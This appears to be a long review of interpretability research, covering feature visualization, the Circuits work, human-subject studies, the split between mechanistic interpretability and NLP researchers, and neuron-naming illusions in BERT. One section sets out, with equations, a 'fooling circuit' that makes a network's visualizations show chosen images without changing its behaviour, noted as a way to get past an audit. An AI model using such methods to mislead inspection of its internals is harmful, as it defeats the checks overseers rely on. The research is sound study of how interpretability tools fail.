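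The regularizer therefore partly determines what a viewer sees. With a weak regularizer, the picture is mostly noise, and with a strong one it contains things that usually occur together in photographs, whether or not the neuron responds to all of them. *Feature Visualization* also describes a "diversity term", which rewards a set of pictures for differing from one another, so that they show more of what excites the neuron. The article warns that this can make unrelated details appear, such as eyes, so an eye in a picture may not mean that the neuron responds to eyes.

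### What the Distill articles claimed

The main argument for synthetic images in Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) was that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Photographs that excite a neuron might all contain dogs even if the neuron responds only to fur. Gradient ascent adds only what raises the activation, so in principle everything in the resulting picture should matter. Google claimed in its announcement of the article that the method could show what every neuron detects in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs.

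The article itself was more careful. For one neuron, simple optimization produced images of eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. Optimizing for more diverse images produced some without eyes, so fur texture was a better description. Photographs that activated the neuron supported this, including one of a spoon with a similar colour and texture. Another neuron responded to cats, foxes and cars. The article also reported that random directions in activation space often look interpretable, though less often than single neurons do. A readable picture is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that direction as a unit. The article concluded that feature visualization alone would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding".

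By March 2020, Olah and Schubert were at the AI company OpenAI. That month, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In* (2020), which made three claims they called speculative: that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits people can understand, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They described their evidence for the third claim as anecdotal.

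The best example in "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" (2020) was a family of neurons in InceptionV1 that the paper said detect curves, each at a different angle. The first of its seven arguments was feature visualization, which it said "establishes a causal link" because everything in the picture was there to make the neuron fire more. The paper also examined the photographs that excited the neurons, and tested the neurons on artificial images of curves with varying angles, curvature and backgrounds. When a photograph was rotated, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next in the family started.

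The other three arguments came from the weights. An earlier, simpler curve detector connects to a later one through a 5×5 grid of weights, one for each relative position. Where the two detect curves at similar angles, the positive weights form the shape of the curve. Where the angles are opposite, the weights along the curve are negative. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve lying end to end. Neurons in the next layer combine the curve detectors to detect circles and spirals. Finally, Olah and colleagues set all the weights by hand according to this account, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

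Most of this evidence does not depend on a regularizer, since neither the artificial curves nor the weights come from gradient ascent on an image. The claim about curve detectors could therefore hold even if feature visualization were unreliable.

The evidence for what more complex neurons detect was weaker. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some of their tests take a lot of effort for such neurons, and wrote that a feature visualization and a set of photographs together were already quite a strong argument. They described a circuit across four layers that detects dogs' heads facing left and right separately and then combines the two. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They left that test of the dog-head circuit to a future article.

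### Tests with human participants

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested how much the pictures help people predict what excites a unit of InceptionV1. Participants saw images that excite the unit strongly and images that excite it weakly. These were either feature visualizations made by the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also excited the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

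The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images. With photographs, a simple baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay participants. The synthetic images do contain information about the unit, but less than a handful of photographs does.

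The comparison may favour photographs, because the participants also had to judge photographs. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. To make the task as easy as possible, they chose test images that excited the unit either very strongly or very weakly, so their figures are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

Their experiment did not test whether synthetic images show what causes a unit to fire, since participants could succeed by recognizing something that merely accompanies the cause. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit, each with a plain square covering a different part. One square reduced the activation as much as possible and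 the other as little as possible, and participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. If a feature visualization shows what causes the unit to fire, it should help people see which square covers the cause.

They recruited 323 people online and collected results from 50 participants in each of five conditions. People who saw no example images were right 60% of the time, presumably because they could guess that the main object mattered. Those who saw synthetic images were right 67% of the time. Other kinds of example image gave results between 66% and 67%. These included a mix of synthetic images and photographs, and photographs blurred everywhere except the most important region. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have given 63%. The two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

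The squares were all the same size and shape, and the researchers tested only some units of one network. Still, they tested the claimed advantage over photographs directly and found no evidence of it.

The group then asked whether progress in AI would solve the problem, since larger networks have more neurons and each neuron might have to represent fewer unrelated things. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine image models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, some trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. They used the task from the 2020 study to test 767 units and collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed all the quality checks.

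Neither larger models nor more training data made units easier to interpret. People scored about 80% with photographs for all nine models, and their scores were lower for some of the newest models than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old. A network trained to resist adversarial examples gave better synthetic images than the ordinary version, but photographs were still more helpful.

The 80% figure also depended on the easy test images. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, scores with photographs fell sharply and scores with synthetic images fell almost to chance. People who had seen what activated a unit most could say little about its behaviour elsewhere in its range. The study covers only single units, so it does not show whether other directions in activation space, which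 Olah and colleagues allowed might be better to study, would be easier to understand.

### Networks that produce misleading pictures

People might do badly on these tests because the pictures are hard to read or because they misrepresent the network. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) examined the second possibility. It first showed that someone with access to a network can make its feature visualizations show almost anything without noticeably changing how the network responds to photographs.

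One method adds a small "fooling circuit" to the network. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The aim is to build a new unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but whose feature visualization shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues trained a classifier, E, to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the images that arise during feature visualization. This is easy, because those images start as noise and never look like photographs. Two more units, B and C, then pass on one signal or the other. With k a very large number, and with ReLU an operation that replaces negative values with zero, the circuit amounts to:

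B = ReLU(D − k·E)

C = ReLU(F − k·(1 − E))

A = B + C

For a photograph, E is 1, so the large negative term makes B zero and A equals the feather signal, F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals the donut signal, D. Gradient ascent then raises the donut signal, because changes to the image have no effect on A through the feather signal.

Geirhos and colleagues built such a circuit for every unit in InceptionV1's last layer and rearranged all the layer's visualizations among its units. They also made visualizations show a picture of their choice, such as the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, and this drop came from a few mistakes by the circuit's classifier.

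The second method needs no classifier, because feature visualization usually drives a unit far above the activation that any photograph produces. The researchers added units that stay at zero for photographs and activate only above that level, where they take over the visualization. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, this made all 512 visualizations look nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

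Both methods require someone to alter the network on purpose. A company might do that to get past an audit, but Geirhos and colleagues did not know whether this was realistic. They mainly wanted to know whether something similar happens in ordinary networks. If a picture explains how a network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units as photographs of cats do. They compared the network's responses to feature visualizations and photographs layer by layer, using the similarity between photographs of the same class as the upper limit for a good visualization. The network processed the visualizations largely along different paths from the photographs, and the researchers concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images.

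That conclusion is stronger than the human studies support. A picture can activate a network in an unusual way and still contain the pattern that a unit responds to, which would explain why participants did better with synthetic images than with none. Geirhos and colleagues also prove that feature visualization can be guaranteed reliable only for a very small set of functions, so there is no guarantee for a network about which nothing is known in advance. The method could still often work on networks that people actually train. They call it a useful tool for studying hidden units and hope for more reliable versions.

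### Selected examples and the defence of qualitative evidence

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that the field relied too much on intuition, which had in some cases caused illusory progress. Their two case studies were saliency methods and methods that interpret single neurons. They wanted researchers to turn intuitions into falsifiable hypotheses, meaning ones that some possible result would prove wrong. "This neuron detects dogs" is hardly falsifiable if the only evidence is a picture that looks like a dog. The occlusion study tested a falsifiable hypothesis, that people who saw the pictures would do better than people who saw photographs.

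*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that hypotheses in causal and mechanistic research now seem closer to being falsifiable, ranging from weakly to moderately so. But it adds that a properly falsifiable claim would need a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success, and that current causal methods still have structural limits.

In 2023 the interpretability researcher Stephen Casper accused MI of cherry-picking, or presenting the best examples as if they were typical. He contrasted the clear pictures at the top of the 2017 article with visualizations of units he had picked at random, which were much harder to read. He also objected that *Zoom In* picked out a few circuits from a network with a huge number of possible ones and did not correct for having considered many hypotheses. Without that correction, some results will look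 real by chance, as the apparent brain activity in the dead salmon did. Casper thought the proposed circuits were good hypotheses, and he praised later work on curve detectors for leaving little room for doubt. But he did not think selected examples were an acceptable standard for research promoted as a way to keep AI safe.

Borowski and colleagues had already tested part of this charge. Their participants did slightly better on units researchers had picked as interpretable than on randomly chosen ones, but the difference was not significant for either synthetic images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59). They concluded that selection was a minor problem. With only ten participants, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also measured whether people could predict a unit's response to extreme images, not whether the researchers' description of the unit was correct.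 Selection can also matter a lot for circuits even if it matters little for pictures of single units.

Casper also asked why anyone needed synthetic images if researchers checked them against photographs. A reader replied that the 2017 article had shown neurons that respond to different aspects of similar photographs, and that only the synthetic images revealed the difference. Casper agreed that synthetic images could add something to photographs, but still thought rigorous tests on tasks would have been better than intuition. The occlusion study supports him, since people who saw both kinds of image did about as well as people who saw only one kind.

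Olah and colleagues had given a more general defence in 2020. They answered the objection that their research was too qualitative to be scientific by pointing out that the discovery of cells was also a qualitative result. They wrote that microscopes had been available for about fifty years but did not become an important scientific tool until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one. They compared interpretability to a young natural science, in which researchers do not yet agree on what to study or how to judge results. Others wanted to evaluate interpretability methods with benchmarks or user studies, but Olah and colleagues proposed making empirical claims about small parts of a network and trying to refute them. Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) asked readers of *Thread*, the introduction to the series of articles that *Zoom In* opened, to treat its contents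 as early exploratory research.

This is a good defence of looking at networks closely before anyone knows what to measure, but a weaker defence of inferring causes from feature visualizations. Hooke drew objects that already existed, whereas a feature visualization is a new image whose content depends on the regularizer. The defence works best for the weights, which researchers can read directly, and for the hand-built curve detectors.

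### Repetition or contemporary criticism

The 2017 article appeared a year before the weight-randomization test for saliency maps, so it could not have taken that result into account. *Zoom In* came later, but its 44 references do not include the 2018 paper on that test. It does cite sceptical work on individual neurons, such as a 2018 study by Morcos and others which suggested that easily understood units matter less to a network. In 2015 the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte had asked whether the appealing pictures in publications were representative, but this was a general warning and did not show the method failing.

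The failures also have different causes. Guided BackProp produced nearly the same map whatever the network had learned, whereas feature visualizations differ between units and people can use them to predict responses. The closest precedent for the fooling circuit is from 2019, when Slack and colleagues built classifiers that detected the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP create and behaved differently on them. Feature visualization can be fooled in the same way because it also relies on inputs unlike any real case. But researchers could not have exposed the problem in ordinary networks by running an older test unchanged. ROAR, for example, deletes pixels from real images, and a feature visualization doesn't have any. Geirhos and colleagues credited the saliency work as a model for their check, but they had to design a new test.

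This failure is therefore new, though it resembles the earlier ones. The two groups also had some contact. The 2017 article thanks Been Kim, who later co-authored both ROAR and *Don't trust your eyes*. Olah and colleagues followed much of the advice that critics were giving at the time, and they checked their curve detectors against photographs, artificial images and weights before the first human study appeared. But they went too far in writing that feature visualization establishes a causal link, a claim that was first tested directly fifteen months later.

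## 2020–2024: How the two communities came to work apart

Many readers of the 2020 Circuits articles had lost faith in saliency maps, and Chris Olah called his work "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from them. In 2021 he and his colleagues turned from image classifiers to language models, whose internals NLP researchers had been studying since about 2016. The two groups had little contact for some time.

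Most of the documented history comes from Saphra and Wiegreffe, who have a stake in the dispute because they write from the NLP side and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the 2019 papers on attention. They did get feedback from Olah and Neel Nanda, among others, and they quote Olah's explanation of the term "mechanistic interpretability."

### A name to set circuits apart from saliency maps

Olah gave that explanation in two social media posts in 2024. Shortly before he left Google Brain, a senior colleague told him on a walk that "all interpretability is bullshit". Saliency maps had put the colleague off the whole subject. Olah wanted a way to tell such people that his work was very different and deserved a second look. When he started the interpretability team at OpenAI, he used the new term for its goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms.

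When he named the field, Olah therefore knew that his colleagues distrusted saliency maps. He describes this distrust in his posts without identifying the experiments behind it, so the posts are only slight evidence of what the early MI researchers had read.

The contrast with saliency maps did not last. Activation patching is slow because it requires a separate run of the network for every component tested. By 2023 Nanda was promoting a faster approximation that uses gradients, which Saphra and Wiegreffe see as the return of gradient-based attribution to MI. Olah himself thinks "mechanistic interpretability" has become an umbrella term for a variety of other things.

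### From image classifiers to language models

In 2020 machine learning researchers still treated vision as the main test of their ideas and language as an application. Saphra counted citations in that year's proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and found that over three times as many papers cited the main vision conference as cited any one of the main NLP conferences. Researchers mostly interpreted image classifiers with gradient-based saliency maps, so reverse-engineering circuits was new in vision.

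NLP researchers had occasionally borrowed saliency maps, but they mostly used probes and studied attention maps, the geometry of activations and single neurons. Some had linked individual neurons to sentiment, syntax or particular phrases, and many had checked such links by intervening on the neurons. Their BlackboxNLP workshop first met in 2018 and became one of the most popular workshops at NLP conferences. In 2020 the field's main association gave interpretability its own track at its annual conference.

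The Anthropic researchers who moved to language in 2021 also made new findings, the best known of which was the induction head, in 2022. Attention heads move information between words in a transformer, and an induction head helps the model continue a repeated pattern. Given "ABABA", it finds an earlier "A" and attends to the "B" that followed it, which helps the model predict another "B". It works only in combination with another head. NLP researchers had already described individual heads with predictable behaviour, but they too were excited by an account of how two heads work together.

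In other respects, Saphra and Wiegreffe argue, the newcomers were continuing an existing field. They trace steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its output, to earlier arithmetic with word vectors. They also group the logit lens with probes. The logit lens, which appeared in a 2020 forum post, treats a middle layer's activations as if they came from the last layer and reads off the word the model would predict. Researchers have criticized it, as they had criticized probes, for giving a largely incomplete causal explanation.

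### Where results appeared and what newcomers read

Many MI researchers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined the field because of the argument that language models could threaten human existence and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. MATS, a mentoring programme for AI alignment research, became a main route into MI after 2021, and charities associated with effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants.

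Mechanistic interpretability (MI) researchers posted results on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two websites where people discuss AI risk, talked on Discord and Slack, and met at invitation-only workshops. Some members of the alignment community opposed formal publication because they thought it would help others build dangerous AI, while others wanted more contact with academics. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLP researchers did not know that the MI community was growing. MI researchers may have taken the NLP researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

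Bereska and Gavves found in their 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, that the most accessible introductions to the field were still blog posts and lists. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that popular guides often start their account of language model research in 2021 or 2022, and cite Nanda's 2024 reading list, *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2*, as one example. A student who relied on such a list could easily miss the control task for probes or the dispute over attention, both from 2019.

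Nanda presented the list as his personal opinion, and he had a defensible reason to keep it short, since he admitted that the pile of papers could intimidate newcomers. But a reader of the 2022 version asked why he had filed a survey of methods for studying networks' internal structure under "the rest of interpretability" when its subject seemed to match his definition of MI. Nanda said this was a fair point. He had only skimmed the survey and got the impression that much of it didn't interest him, though he meant to read it properly.

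Stephen Casper, who also complained about cherry-picked neurons in 2023, devoted another post in the same series to these habits. He had often heard people in the AI safety interpretability community advise junior researchers to dive into projects rather than read much of the literature. Casper agreed that nothing replaces project experience, but he thought the advice was likely to produce insularity and blind spots. He had also heard people divide the field into mechanistic and "traditional" interpretability, using the second term somewhat pejoratively. To show how much interpretability work lay outside the community, he cited a survey he had helped write, in which only one of the 21 subsections on methods dealt with circuits and only four drew heavily on work from AI safety researchers.

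Casper was reporting what he had heard, and nobody has measured how common the advice was. His count also reflects how the survey divided the field. Still, he belonged to the AI safety community and shared its aims, so his report is harder to dismiss as a complaint from a rival field.

### Complaints from NLP researchers

More MI researchers began publishing at academic conferences around 2023, and the complaints became public at about the same time. Most were short posts on social media, which Saphra and Wiegreffe collected.

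Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP and a co-author of *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, said a paper about reading and controlling language models through their activations was important work but failed to engage with about five years of research on the same topics, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas joked that it was "that time of the year when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel, who had worked on *Amnesic Probing*, wrote that many of the claims in a post that used an autoencoder had appeared before. He suspected that many of the findings did not need the autoencoder, and added that the failure to acknowledge earlier work was "not atypical".

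Others objected to particular claims of novelty. Yoav Artzi thought an ability reported in language models was probably not new, because it reminded him of an example in a 2014 paper on word vectors. He granted that current models probably did it much better. In 2024, after MI researchers found that some concepts form curved shapes in activation space, Tim Davidson called the rediscovery both exciting and concerning and recommended earlier work that would let them skip some steps.

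The complaints show that specialists recognized their own results in MI papers, and several of them had written the earlier papers. They don't show how often this happened, since people rarely post about papers that cite the literature properly. One critic, Michael Saxon, complained that many people studying language models did not engage seriously with NLP publications, but he also blamed policies that made it harder for junior NLP researchers to circulate drafts. NLP conferences had restricted such drafts during review, which also discouraged MI researchers from submitting there. The association had dropped the policy by 2024.

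### Whether "superposition" renamed "entanglement"

Besides pointing out missing citations, Casper claimed that the safety community had renamed whole lines of research. For example, circuit researchers have to guess what program a network is running, which he considered close to program synthesis, the long-established and difficult problem of generating programs automatically. A 2022 method called contrast-consistent search trains a probe to tell true statements from false ones without labels. Casper said "contrastive probing" would be a better name, and that the paper introducing the method did not engage with the literature on probes.

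Casper's longest example concerned polysemantic neurons and superposition, which Olah and colleagues had proposed in 2020 as the cause of polysemanticity. Deep learning researchers had been writing about "entangled" representations, which mix several factors together, since at least 2012. Casper also listed other terms for similar ideas.

| Earlier term | Source Casper gives | What it described | Nearest MI idea |
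|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed coding | Thorpe, 1989 | Representing more concepts than there are dimensions | Superposition |
| Entanglement | Bengio and colleagues, 2012 | Representations that mix several factors across neurons | Polysemantic neurons |
| Superposition | Arora and colleagues, 2016 | Word vectors that combine a word's several meanings | Superposition, in word vectors instead of neurons |
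| Semantic bottlenecking | Losch and colleagues, 2019 | A layer built to separate the factors | Layers or tools that separate features |

A little algebra shows where these ideas coincide. Suppose a layer has d neurons and represents n features. Feature i has strength xᵢ on a given input and a direction vᵢ of length one, so the layer's activations are h = Σ xᵢvᵢ. Reading off feature j with a dot product gives

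vⱼ · h = xⱼ + Σ xᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all i other than j.

The sum on the right is interference from the other features. If there are no more features than neurons, the directions can all be perpendicular, in which case the interference is zero. The neurons can still be polysemantic. With two neurons and the feature directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, each neuron responds to both features, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees separates them completely. A researcher in either tradition could call this layer entangled or its neurons polysemantic and mean the same thing.

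If there are more features than neurons, the directions cannot all be perpendicular, and no rotation will separate them. For example, three features in two dimensions can have directions 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and setting negative readings to zero recovers the right answer. When the first two are both present, each reads 1/2 instead of 1. The scheme works well only if few features are active at once. MI researchers have called this arrangement superposition since Anthropic studied it in small models in 2022, and it is why SAEs use a dictionary with more items than the layer has neurons.

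"Polysemantic" largely renamed "entangled", but "superposition" in the later sense is a specific explanation of why a neuron might be polysemantic. Its closest precedents are Thorpe's and Arora's work, and the literature on entanglement did not necessarily anticipate it. The 2020 definition was looser, describing a circuit that spreads a feature across many neurons. That is also true of the two-neuron example that a rotation solves, so Casper's criticism fits the 2020 article better than the 2022 work.

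The aims also differed. Casper quotes Locatello and colleagues, who wrote in 2019 that a disentangled representation should be compact, interpretable and independent of any one task. Researchers usually try to train a model to have such a representation, whereas Olah and colleagues wanted to understand networks that others had trained for something else, and an SAE's dictionary is far from compact. Olah and colleagues mentioned the disentanglement literature in 2020 without citing any of it. They called its problem essentially the same as theirs, but said that it tended to focus on known features inside generative models, which produce new data such as images. Casper replied that he could not see why this mattered. It doesn't change the concept of disentanglement, but it matters for testing, because researchers who know the true features can check whether a method has found them, and nobody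 has a list of the true features of an ordinary network.

Casper had a stronger case about one of the proposed remedies. In 2022 Anthropic trained language models with an activation function that makes neurons in a layer compete, to try to make each neuron easier to interpret. Competition between neurons was an old idea called lateral inhibition, and AlexNet, the image classifier that helped start the deep learning boom in 2012, had used a form of it. He thought Anthropic's paper discussed this earlier work so little that the technique looked newer than it was. He acknowledged that a 2022 paper on entanglement by Elhage and colleagues discussed related work much more thoroughly than the 2017 and 2020 articles had, and that he might have some details wrong.

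### Replies to Casper

Readers of the post disagreed about how much of this was a fault. One commenter found much of the post interesting but "phrased overly strongly". They thought it possible, but far from obvious, that circuit research requires program synthesis, and considered "reinventing" far too strong a word for not having read that literature. They also defended work on small problems, arguing that toy problems in science have often led to theories that help with real ones. Casper accepted the general point but replied that toy circuits were fundamentally easier to explain than real ones, and that about six years of circuit research had not shown a clear trend towards competitive engineering tools.

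Another reader strongly downvoted the post, arguing that reframing and reinventing ideas can be valuable and that Casper had caricatured the case for it. People who approach a problem afresh may see something that specialists overlook, and the geometry of superposition is a plausible example. Casper, who posts as scasper, did not object to productive reframing in general but asked what anyone had gained from it in this case. He said that the new vocabulary had confused and limited him. He also thought that the older literature had produced useful methods for making networks interpretable by design and that the safety community had not. He thought the main harm was redundant research, more than the missing citations.

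Some commenters supported Casper with their own examples. One said that research by Geiger, Icard and Potts seemed closely related to causal scrubbing, a method AI safety researchers had developed in 2022 to test whether a hypothesis about a network explains its behaviour. Since 2020, Geiger and his colleagues had been studying when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a network. The commenter had not looked closely and offered this only as a possible case of duplication. Another commenter, who had recently started working on interpretability, had just spent a week skimming the wider XAI literature and found his references timely.

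Nanda distinguishes MI from other interpretability research partly by its aims and partly by its culture. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that defining the field was "an annoyingly fuzzy question", then described an extremely high standard, that of understanding a system's internal cognition. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, an introductory talk, Nanda (2024) stated the field's core hypothesis, that models learn algorithms people can understand, and said that researchers must reverse-engineer them "without tricking ourselves". His 2022 guide had avoided a strict technical definition and described the field as one that "feels distinct" in its culture, research taste and ideas about what counts as knowledge.

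The aim separates MI from saliency maps, but much less clearly from NLP research, some of which had also intervened on a model's internals to find out what those internals do. In 2024 Andreas still could not tell mechanistic from non-mechanistic work, and he suspected the difference was mainly in the authors' social networks.

### Signs of convergence

The two communities had begun to mix during these arguments. In 2023 Nanda rewrote one of his studies for academic readers and submitted it to a peer-reviewed conference. He said this took considerable effort, but he hoped it would make academics more interested in MI. Belinkov publicly invited MI researchers to submit to NLP venues, even if they disagreed with other approaches, and several MI researchers joined a panel on the divide at BlackboxNLP that year. Nanda conceded there that MI researchers had become interested in general machine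 learning conferences but not in specialized NLP venues.

Organizers of MI meetings, meanwhile, often invited established NLP researchers to speak, and many NLP researchers started to call their work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to funding and student interest. Funders were looking for people to support, and when Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech asked prospective PhD students which area excited them most, they overwhelmingly named mechanistic interpretability. Nanda welcomed the spread of the term beyond effective altruism. Saphra and Wiegreffe were more guarded, because a shared label can make the two groups seem united while they continue to duplicate each other's work.

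Later contacts between the two communities went beyond the label. Casper and Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with researchers from several companies and universities. Christopher Potts, one of the three researchers whose work Casper's commenter had compared with causal scrubbing, wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) for a meeting of academic and industry researchers organized by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. Nanda also told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that publishes long interviews, that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective.

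## 2021–2026: Naming neurons from the inputs that excite them most

Researchers in both communities have named neurons in much the same way. They run a large dataset through the network, sort the inputs by how strongly each one activates the neuron, and read the top ten or twenty. If all of these are about military history, they conclude that the neuron detects military history. Because the inputs are real, researchers don't have to worry about what a regularizer added, as they do with synthetic images.

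An obvious theme among the inputs that most excite a neuron does not show that the neuron is a meaningful unit of the network, or that the theme also fits inputs further down the ranking. Readers are tempted to draw both conclusions, but researchers had evidence against the first by 2013 and against the second by 2021.

### Images ranked along random directions

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) is best known for the discovery of adversarial examples, but its first experiment is about naming neurons. Let φ(x) be the vector of a layer's activations on an image x. To name neuron i, earlier researchers had looked for the images with the largest φ(x) · eᵢ, where eᵢ is that neuron's own direction. Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random vector v and ranked images by φ(x) · v, using images the network had not seen in training.

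On handwritten digits, the images that activated one neuron most all contained a diagonal straight stroke, while the images that scored highest along one random direction all had a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, the top photographs for a neuron or a random direction also shared a visible feature. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that single neurons are no better than random directions for studying what a layer represents.

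This makes a coherent list of inputs weaker evidence that a neuron is meaningful, just as readable pictures of random directions later weakened the evidence from feature visualizations. A layer with a fixed number of neurons has infinitely many directions, and the network cannot be using each one as a separate detector.

Their evidence was a few rows of pictures, with no count of how often people found a theme. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested the claim quantitatively on AlexNet. It measured how well each unit matched concepts that people could recognize, then applied a random rotation to the layer, so that each new axis mixed many of the old units. The rotation significantly reduced interpretability, but it should have made no difference if interpretability were a property of typical directions. For most concepts, a single unit matched better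 than the best mixture.

Neurons in AlexNet are therefore somewhat special, and the 2013 conclusion was too strong. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the principal components of AlexNet's activations, the directions along which the activations vary most, gave more complete and more understandable explanations than neurons did. Researchers should still follow the practical lesson from 2013 and rank the inputs along some random directions too before interpreting a neuron's list.

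Szegedy and colleagues also warned that looking at the top images "does not explain the behavior on the rest of its domain", but they did not check whether the themes held for other images.

### One neuron in several datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) describe coming across the problem while looking for meaningful neurons in a language model. In a pilot study with one dataset, many neurons seemed to have clear meanings, but many of those meanings disappeared when they tried a second dataset.

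For the full study, they ran 624,712 English sentences from four collections through BERT: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia at large, and 198,085 from online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's 768 activations at a special marker. Researchers commonly use these activations to represent the whole sentence.

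Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the sentences that most activated neuron 221 had a different theme in each dataset. Among the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences all opened with a date and were about a football stadium, the Battle of Britain and a record contract. In the novels, the top sentences described people taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. A researcher with only one of these datasets could have named the neuron with confidence, but each dataset would have led to a different name. Bolukbasi and colleagues stress that neuron 221 is not special.

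To find out how common this was, they put together sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set and noted whether the sentences shared a pattern, which could be a topic, a phrase or a feature such as length. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top sentences or random ones.

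| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The top sentences have more in common than random ones, so the annotators were not just imagining patterns. But random directions did as well as neurons, as in 2013, and this time the result was quantified. Where annotators found a pattern, it covered an average of 6.8 of the ten sentences for neurons and 6.9 for random directions. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections.

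The samples are small, and the study covers only the last layer of one model. Bolukbasi and colleagues thought the illusion also occurs in earlier layers, based on an informal look at two of them.

#### Three proposed causes

Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the illusion to the datasets, to the way BERT arranges sentences, and to the annotators.

Each collection is a narrow sample of English, and BERT places it in its own region of activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its activations with high accuracy. The sentences that excite a neuron most therefore come from a different region in each collection, and can be about different things while activating the neuron equally strongly. The researchers compared the collections in pairs for every neuron, and the ranges of the ten highest activations overlapped in 38% of the comparisons.

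This explains why the patterns differ between collections, but not why patterns appear at all. To explain that, they proposed *local semantic coherence*. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so sentences about mathematics, for example, form a cluster. The sentences furthest along almost any direction will probably come from a few such clusters, and so have something in common. But even if those sentences are about mathematics, the direction may not represent mathematics, because moving along it from another starting point may not lead to more mathematical sentences. Local semantic coherence might also explain the 2013 result, for which Szegedy and colleagues gave no cause.

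Bolukbasi and colleagues tested this by checking whether the top ten sentences were about as close to one another as each was to its nearest neighbours in the full space. The overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions that annotators had found meaningful and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). The researchers concluded that the patterns come mainly from local clusters. The difference supports that explanation, but both overlaps are small for a measure that can reach 1, so "mainly" may be too strong.

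The illusion persisted when the researchers removed the 1% of sentences that lay furthest from the rest, and again when they removed 10%. Unusual sentences could otherwise have been a simpler explanation, because the furthest 1% of Quora questions took up 48% of all top-ten places, and a single question about a Dr. Dre lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons.

Some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others. One found 23 patterns in 40 sets, and another found 40 patterns in 25 sets (a set could have more than one).

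The researchers also found that some directions do have a stable meaning. They sorted the sentences in each collection into five equal groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted how often each of 915 common words occurred in each group. Within a single collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the five groups for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs, this happened in all four collections, which would almost never occur by chance. The words were mostly very common, such as "can", "is" and "that". A person reading ten sentences would notice that they were all about songs, but probably not that "can" was slightly more frequent than usual.

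Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended running such experiments on several datasets.

### Descriptions written and scored by GPT-4

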